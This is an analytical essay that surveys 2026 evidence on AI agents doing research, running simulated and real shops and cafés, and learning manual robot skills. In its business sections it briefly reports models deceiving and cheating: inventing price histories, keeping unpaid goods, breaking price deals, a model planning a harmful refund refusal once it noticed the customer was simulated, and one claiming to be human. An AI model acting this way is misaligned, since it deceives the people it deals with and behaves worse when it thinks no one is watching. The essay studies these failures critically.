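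On 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least help, a median of 69.9 bits, while the open model GLM 5.3 needed 102.4. A model that needs K bits would come up with the idea without hints at least once in 2^K attempts on average, which for Fable 5.1 is about once in 10^21. This is only a lower limit on the model's chances, and a brilliant scientist would also be very unlikely to come up with one particular paper's idea unprompted. Wen and colleagues warn that a model needn't score much better than this to have good ideas of its own. The gap between the two models is more informative, because it suggests that the weak models in *IdeaTaste* understate how close the best ones come to human research.

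### Carrying an open question through to a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the stages of research that follow a proposal, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

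Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for renting processors. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. The authors even thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in what came next:

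- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented those weak negative results as findings.
- They didn't respond creatively to criticism. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The agent working on tabular data ruled out six approaches in 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no such detector could work.
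- They managed their resources badly, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit.

The first three are failures of research judgement, and citation data can do least to correct the third. The AI reviews never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process, but this is weak evidence that they could provide a training signal. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer who rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

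Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The agents also had six days for work that had taken people months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They reran one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw most of the same failures, although that agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. They couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

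*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested this kind of decision separately. Models had to choose between two ways to continue a long research or engineering task, and each pair of options was shown in both orders. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, choosing correctly in both orders for 59.7% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Research with a score to improve

The same model that failed the shadow evaluations did well when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. The study covered ten kinds of behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes,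 received a score and tried again.

The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the new method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy test.

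The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

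Those 150 attempts probably explain much of the difference from the shadow evaluations. People had already chosen the problem, and the score showed immediately whether a method was failing. An agent with mediocre judgement can succeed under these conditions by trying many things and keeping what works. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer.

*TasteVal* gives better evidence of judgement, because it measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. They had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. If the expert needed 40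 hours of processor time to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

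This is strong evidence that the newest models can choose experiments at least as well as experts when the problem is fixed and feedback is quick. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have those features. A developer could use similar tasks for training as well as testing, because a model can repeat them and a program can score them. But they don't let a model practice deciding which problem deserves the effort.

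## Running a business for months, where attempts cannot be repeated

A business's accounts show whether it made money, which is a clear measure of success that research lacks. But the result takes months, and each attempt changes the conditions for the next. A café that disappoints its customers in June has fewer of them in July, and the manager can't go back to June and try a different menu. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel notes that learning without resets in a changing world is an open problem in reinforcement learning.

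### Which decision earned the money

Credit assignment means working out which of many decisions produced a result. Standard RLVR does little of this, because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is acceptable when a model can try a mathematics problem thousands of times, since useful steps appear more often in the attempts that pass. But a shop's annual profit depends on thousands of orders, prices and conversations, and there is only one profit figure by which to judge them all.

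Suppose, for illustration, that a manager makes 3,000 decisions a year, and that each independently adds $10 to the profit or takes $10 away, with even chances. The variance of the annual profit is then 3,000 × 10² = 300,000, which gives a standard deviation of about $548. Changing one decision from bad to good moves the profit by only $20. To detect that difference reliably from annual profits alone, the manager would need this many years under each choice:

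n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 300,000 / 20² = 11,760.

The same years would also provide information about the other 2,999 decisions, so the requirement is less extreme than it looks, but no real shop could supply that many years of data.

Reinforcement learning has two common ways to reduce the problem. One is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final result from the current situation. If the predicted year-end balance rises from $9,000 to $9,200 after an order, the order immediately gets $200 of credit. But the critic, too, has to learn from completed years, and its errors become errors in the training signal. The other way, which is possible only in a simulator, is to copy the shop at the moment of a decision and run both choices from there with everything else equal.

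### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI systems in charge of businesses to see what goes wrong, built such a simulator. A language model runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), each of these jobs was simple, but a full run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops of irrelevant activity, from which they rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear link to when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

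The current version gives the model $500 and one simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that it adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and sales depend on the day, season, weather and price. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs. These results come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and its September post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

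| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

All seven models multiplied their starting money at least eighteenfold, so staying coherent for a simulated year is no longer the obstacle it was in early 2025. They still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance, though this is a calculation and not a score a person achieved.

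OpenAI's models improved a great deal within a few months, while Anthropic's did not. The differences between Opus 4.7, 5 and 5.5 could be chance, since the averages come from so few runs and have margins of error of $1,000 to $2,000. But Opus 4.8 did so much worse than 4.7 that Andon Labs suspected a fault in its own test. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explained the drop by saying that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8 described removing a part of the training that was meant to develop business skills.

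If he is right, developers evidently had some way to train such skills, at least well enough to raise a simulated score. It would also suggest that a newer and generally stronger model didn't pick them up from its other training. But this is one uncontrolled comparison, and Anthropic may have changed other things between the two models.

### Shops with real customers

The first real shop was a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a collaboration with Andon Labs, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the store for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that the model for a time claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

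For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash to set goals and approve strategies. This time the store made money, and The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because Anthropic made several changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better model. The weakness also persisted in another AI-run vending machine, which Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

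Andon Labs had installed seven real machines by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Petersson says the machines hardly worked at first, worked tolerably after about six months, and then became too easy, so the company moved on to a shop and a café. Both need human staff. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents in charge of buying, customers and deliveries, while people do the physical work.

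An agent named Luna, running on Claude models, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 1 April 2026 with a budget of $100,000. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* attributes to Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft a "new Turing test" in which an AI system has to turn the same sum into $1,000,000 of profit. After five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), Luna had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left. The AI models alone had cost about $20,000.

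The true loss was probably larger, because Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately. If the takings went back into the budget, Luna had spent about $60,000. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, which comes to $37,500 over five months. Rent and AI costs would have used up nearly all of the $60,000, leaving almost nothing for stock and two full-time employees.

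Luna priced a history book at $48 when it normally sells for $25, and a visiting reporter found a jumble of gifts, games and paperbacks and no other customers. Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, and even then Andon Labs had to prompt it to search its memory for the policy. etailment reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview that Slashdot quotes, that Luna was a decent manager but that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI holding a checklist.

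Another agent, Mona, opened Andon Café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, running at first on Google's Gemini. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-off costs. Mona arranged electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating competently enough, but was worse at buying stock. Willison (2026) quotes an account of how it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and too much bread on some days and none on others. An Andon Labs employee blamed the context window, since Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it.

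Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the mistakes changed. Gemini had agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to exploit, but it also turned away an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a barista said that Mona now counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The café had no cinnamon buns when the reporter asked for one, because Mona hadn't ordered any.

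Mona caused the shortage when it stopped buying any fresh food, after noticing in the summer that unsold pastries went to waste, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14. By November the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

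This is a failure of credit assignment. The records showed every pastry that was thrown away, but not the customers who left because there were no pastries. Mona made the same kind of mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café had sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

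It is hard to say how much of the losses to blame on the AI. New shops often lose money, and nobody ran the same café with a human manager for comparison. The switch from Gemini to GPT wasn't a fair test either, as Petersson acknowledges, because Gemini had managed the café during a burst of newspaper publicity. The individual mistakes are better evidence of the AI's skill than the café's accounts. Most café owners know, without a year of sales data, that a café with no food will lose its lunch customers.

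In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models also think up their own online businesses and run them for real. Early entries included a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a site named Santa Picked Up. Eight of these businesses had made a total of 11 sales and lost a total of $1,142. The sums are small and the results are early, but so far models are much better at running a simulated vending machine than at finding something people want to buy.

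### What scripted customers leave out

A simulated business can be run repeatedly, so a developer could use it for training as well as testing. But a model can learn from the simulator only what its designers put in. If a formula sets demand from the season, the weather and the price, the model can learn that formula. It can't learn that customers walk out when the display case is empty, or how to deal with a journalist who is trying to trick it, unless the designers included those situations.

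Leaving the consequences of cheating out of a simulator may be worse than leaving out customers. The September post from Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest between rival machines, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A real supplier could sue or warn others. Unless the simulator imposes similar consequences, profit becomes a proxy that a model can raise by cheating, and training on it would teach the model to cheat.

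Models can also detect that they are in a simulation. Petersson reports that Claude Fable considered denying a customer a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and the refusal would hurt nobody.

Andon Labs proposes combining real businesses with simulation. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues in simulation from there. The early turns of the simulation look real to the agent, and the company can repeat them as often as it likes. In one trial, it went back to the moment when a listener asked an AI-run radio station for a song associated with Nazi marches. Gemini had originally played the song. Over 25 repeats for each model, Grok 4.3 played it more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

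This works well when a decision is good or bad in itself. It helps much less with choosing the café's opening hours, because everything after the copy is simulated, including the customers who might come in at seven in the morning. The café would have to open at seven to find out whether real customers would come.

### How long a task models can finish

AI companies may not need a realistic business simulator if a model that can handle long coding jobs can also run a business for months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how well models handle long jobs. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon completes tasks that take a person two hours in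 half of its attempts, however long the model takes.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's horizon could be much longer.

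These horizons are for self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, the kind that suits RLVR best. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons in more fields using other organisations' benchmarks, none of which involved running a business. In mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, the best models then had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. A task's length alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model can do it, and a horizon measured in one field can be badly wrong for another.

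On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 completed 31% to 44% of tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours, which puts its horizon for computer use at very roughly an hour. That is many times longer than the 2025 horizon of a minute or two, but less than a tenth of the best horizon for software tasks.

### From 16 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. To extend a horizon that far, we need an assumption about how success falls with length. Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), examined the simplest one, which is that a model has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon:

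success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. With h = 16 hours, a 40-hour week succeeds 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of the time. A 167-hour month succeeds about 0.07% of the time, or once in 1,400 attempts.

METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so we can test the assumption. Setting 2^(−t/16) equal to 0.8 gives a predicted length of t = 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the prediction is even further above the measurement.

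So the model fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. But its success rate also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so success over a month looks less unlikely. The table compares three curves that all give 50% at 16 hours. The first assumes a constant failure rate. In the second, the failure rate declines as the work goes on, with success = 2^(−(t/h)^0.69). The third is an S-shaped curve like those METR fits to its data, with success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.84). The exponents 0.69 and 0.84 make the second and third curves match the measured 80% horizon.

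| Task length | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 27% | 32% |
| 167 hours | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |

The last two curves fit the same two measurements but differ by a factor of four at one month, and the constant-rate figure differs from both by a factor of more than 40. I wouldn't rely on any of the figures in the bottom row.

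 They stretch the data to ten times the longest length that METR considers reliable.

Recovering from errors would change these estimates more than the choice of curve. The constant-rate formula assumes that every counted error makes the attempt fail. If a model learned to catch and repair a share r of those errors, its horizon would grow from h to h / (1 − r), so repairing half of them would double it. A model with a 16-hour horizon would need to catch and repair about 90% of them to have an even chance of finishing a 167-hour month. Agents have room to improve, since those in *OSWorld 2.0* put little effort into checking their own work.

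A business can survive many errors without fixing them. Mona wasted some money on three thousand rubber gloves, but the café opened the next morning as usual. The damage came from mistakes that nobody flagged and that went on for months, such as the missing pastries and the forgotten attendance policy. A coding model can see from a failed unit test that something is wrong, whereas an empty café could have many causes.

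### Whether long tasks break down into short ones

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the length of tasks central to her well-known 2020 forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Her "effective horizon length" is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a change to a model made it better or worse. In her forecast, the computation needed for training rises in proportion to this length, so training takes about a million times as much computation if a result takes a year to arrive instead of half a minute.

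Cotra didn't know which horizon length would apply to transformative AI, so she gave a weight of 20% to horizons of up to about 17 minutes, 30% to horizons between that and 12 days, and 15% to longer ones, with the rest on other approaches. In a 2022 update she shifted weight towards short horizons because it had come to seem more plausible that training on short tasks would be enough. Progress since then supports that shift, at least for software. Models that start from text prediction, which gives feedback at every token, now complete software tasks that take a person two working days.

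The argument for expecting the same in business is that a long job consists of short ones. A shopkeeper's year is made up of emails, orders, price changes and rotas, and a developer can train a model on each of these separately. The model can keep notes to connect one day with the next and review its accounts every week, as a person would. On this view, developers don't need to train models on whole years of work.

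Vending-Bench gives this argument some support, since the leading models no longer lose track of what they are doing between one simple job and the next. But running a business takes more than keeping going. Petersson found that the AI-run radio stations sold advertising and then spent the money on new songs almost as soon as it arrived, with no sign of a longer plan. Someone also has to decide which short tasks are worth doing, and the value of that choice may not be clear for months.

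For example, Mona made a mistake with the pastries despite being able to place an order and reduce waste, which are both short tasks. Now that people have noticed the mistake, a developer could easily turn it into a short exercise with a sales record, an empty display case and a question about what to order. The exercise was much harder to write before anyone knew it was needed.

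## Skilled manual work, where little of the skill is recorded

The AI agents that ran Andon Labs' shop and café left the physical work to people. Manual work is often easier to check than management, since anyone can see within minutes whether a shirt is folded. But it is hard to train AI systems to do it, because instructions and videos leave out much of what skilled workers do with their hands.

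### What a recording leaves out

Suppose someone holds a 300-gram glass between finger and thumb. It weighs about 3 newtons, and only friction keeps it from falling. The friction at each of the two contacts can be at most μ times the grip force, where μ is lower for slippery surfaces, so

grip force ≥ weight / (2μ).

If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5 for a dry glass, the finger and thumb each have to press with 3 newtons. If condensation halves μ, they each have to press with 6. A video would look much the same in both cases, and the instruction "hold the glass firmly" doesn't specify either force. People tighten their grip when they feel the glass begin to slip, without calculating the force.

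In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how much a hand senses. The hand's hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and the muscles and tendons also sense force. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she failed several times to pick one up, fumbled to turn it the right way round, and took four times as long.

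Collins called this kind of bodily skill somatic tacit knowledge and didn't consider it a lasting barrier to machines. The dispute among roboticists is mostly about where the training data will come from.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

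The usual explanation, which Moravec also gave, is that animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make those skills very good and almost effortless. On this account, abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and badly, which makes it look harder than it is.

This explains why people underestimate manual skill, but the age of a skill is a poor guide to whether a machine can learn it. Animals could walk long before any had skilled hands, yet *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) reports that training in simulation works well for robots that walk or even do backflips, and is notoriously unreliable for robots that handle objects. Vision is ancient too, and computers have been good at labelling pictures for over a decade. Developers had plenty of training material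 for walking and vision, but have lacked it for manual skill.

### The arithmetic of the data gap

Most of the new robot systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. The model predicts the next second or so of movement, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to what the demonstrator did. As in text prediction, the recording contains the correct answer, so developers need recordings more than a way to score attempts.

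Ken Goldberg, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Ambi Robotics, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and pictures used to train a large model. Robot training needs video paired with the robot's motor commands, and the largest collection he knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of it. That collection took under a year to gather, and at roughly that pace, matching the amount of text and pictures would take about 100,000 years.

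Goldberg takes the 100,000 years from a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the conversion, but a rough check gives a similar answer. Ord's estimate for GPT-4 was ten trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take

10¹³ × 0.75 / 250 = 3 × 10¹⁰ minutes,

or about 57,000 years without a break. Pictures and the larger text collections of newer models would add to that.

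The forecast depends on the pace of data collection, which has risen quickly. Robbyant, the company behind *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), used about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of two-armed robot. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours without a robot present, by giving people handheld grippers with cameras attached. These recordings cover more than 260 tasks in over 1,700 settings, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*. In a press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have trained a model on over a million hours of video that people filmed from their own point of view.

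| Collection | Hours | Years, round the clock | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot collection known to Goldberg, 2025 | 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Robbyant's robot data | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| Xiaomi's handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Ambi's parcel-sorting robots | 190,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Dyna's first-person video | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

The bigger collections are bigger partly because they leave something out. Ambi's robots recorded real movements, but only for sorting parcels. Xiaomi's grippers recorded how a tool moved, and Xiaomi then had to adapt the model to real robot arms. Dyna's video contains no robot movements.

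Nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of data as a language model. Current robot models are built on models already trained on text and pictures, so they don't have to learn what a kettle is from robot data. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a poor forecast of how long robots will take to become useful, though it does show how little robot data exists. Goldberg uses it to argue for putting robots to work at narrow jobs now, since they can collect data while earning money.

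### Whether touch can be left out

Brooks objects that more hours of data won't help if they record the wrong thing. He points out that computers learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge collections of examples, but that engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. These techniques grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Writing, similarly, is a very old technology for sending language to someone who isn't there.

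People have never had to send touch over a distance, so they have no comparable way to capture, store and replay it. Brooks concludes that companies that train robots on video alone are probably making an expensive mistake. He names Figure, which announced that it would use first-person video, and Tesla, whose workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores. He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in the question, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.

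The match experiment only partly supports him. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, so sight and the feeling in the rest of her hand were enough to do it slowly. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video lacks.

Folding laundry, a common robot demonstration, is a poor test of Brooks's argument. Benjie Holson, a colleague he quotes, points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with a simple pinch, can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and can be off by a centimetre or more without spoiling the result. A robot could therefore become excellent at folding and still be unable to fasten a button.

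Some developers have begun to record force. The Chinese hand-maker ROBOTERA (2026) describes a demonstration from November in which people wore an exoskeleton that recorded their hand movements and the force at their fingertips. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model learned from these recordings and controlled a pair of five-fingered robot hands. It succeeded 75% of the time at striking a match, lighting a lamp and putting the match in water, 60% at preparing banana yogurt, and 80% at scooping granola. These are a supplier's figures for three chosen tasks, but they suggest Brooks was right to ask for touch data and perhaps too pessimistic about how soon somebody would collect some.

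### Two robot models in unfamiliar rooms

Two of the leading models of 2026 use camera images and the robot's joint positions, but no touch data. Their developers measured all the success rates that follow.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence whose training data includes demonstrations on many kinds of robot, first-person video of people and attempts by earlier models. In most of the demonstrations, a person steered the robot by remote control (teleoperation). The researchers tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. It had to follow sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects away and wiping up spills, and did much better than the company's two previous models.

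Across all tests, the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training. It succeeded 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks and at tasks it had learned only on other types of robot. For example, it folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time on a large industrial robot for which the company had collected no laundry data. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' experience but had also never folded a shirt with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. The comparison doesn't show that the model folds as well as a person, because the operators weren't using their own hands.

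It is also unclear how new the tasks were to the model. It could put a sweet potato in an air fryer if someone talked it through the steps, and after further training on those instructions it could do it alone. The company had never set out to collect data on this task, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* found that one of the public collections in the training data showed a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks the model had never seen.

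Xiaomi ran a cleaner test of what extra data contributes. It trained copies of a five-billion-weight model on different amounts of gripper data, gave each copy the same further training on robots, and tested them in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The robot training had included all four test tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a sofa and organising a table.

| Gripper data | Overall success rate |
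|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points, and doubling the size of the model at 20,000 hours added another four. With shoes, the copy trained without gripper data failed every time, and the one trained with 20,000 hours of it succeeded 75% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can learn something from movements recorded without a robot. The experiment didn't use the developers' full 100,000 hours, so it doesn't show how far the improvement continues.

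They also taught the model four new jobs, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer, using 36 hours of demonstrations in total. It succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model. Each model had only ten tries per job, but a 35-point gap over 40 tries each is unlikely to be luck.

Results on a wider range of tasks are much lower. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 13.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a test with 42 simulated tasks, some of which require precision or memory. That was the best result among the ten models compared in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. In a simulated kitchen, it completed 80% of simple tasks it had trained on but only 32% of new combinations of them. Success on a handful of household jobs is therefore weak evidence of how a model would cope with a working day of varied ones.

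The evidence for factories is thinner. Dyna Robotics claims that adding more first-person video, while keeping the robot data the same, raised success at high-precision manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. It also claims that one model learned to twist open a bottle cap with five-fingered hands from 13 minutes of additional data. These figures so far come only from a press release, but if independent tests confirm them, they will be strong evidence against Brooks's view of video.

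### Practising on real objects

In a simulator, robots can practise by trial and error thousands of times, as coding models do. Simulation works for walking and flying, but Goldberg explains that handling objects depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic details of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots trained in simulation therefore often fail with real objects, and the same problem limits what anyone can conclude from Claude Fable 5.2's improvement with a simulated robot.

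Internet videos have a similar weakness. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

Robots can also practise on the real thing. Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues reused recordings of such attempts:

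1. They collected good and bad attempts by people and earlier models, including the specialists.
2. People marked the mistakes and gave each attempt a quality score from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded how long it took.
3. During training, the model saw these labels along with the images and the instruction, so it learned how a quick, clean attempt differs from a slow, clumsy one.
4. When they used the model, they asked for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed faster than about 85% of the recorded attempts.

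The resulting model roughly matched each specialist's success rate and folded laundry and built boxes faster. When the researchers left out either the labels or the recordings of robots working on their own, the model did worse at all of these tasks. Failed attempts are therefore useful for training as long as someone labels them as failures.

Real-world practice is slow, because a robot can't fold a shirt faster than its arms can move, and somebody or something has to unfold the shirt before the next try. Robots can get some of this practice while doing paid work. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded the 22 years of data in the table. A machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps.

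Such data is plentiful but repetitive, and variety seems to matter a great deal. Ai and colleagues retrained their model twice, once without the most varied fifth of its robot data and once without a random fifth. Removing the varied data hurt its performance on new tasks much more. Another million hours of data on handling parcels would probably do little for a robot that has to work in kitchens.

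### Chatbot advice for beginners in a laboratory

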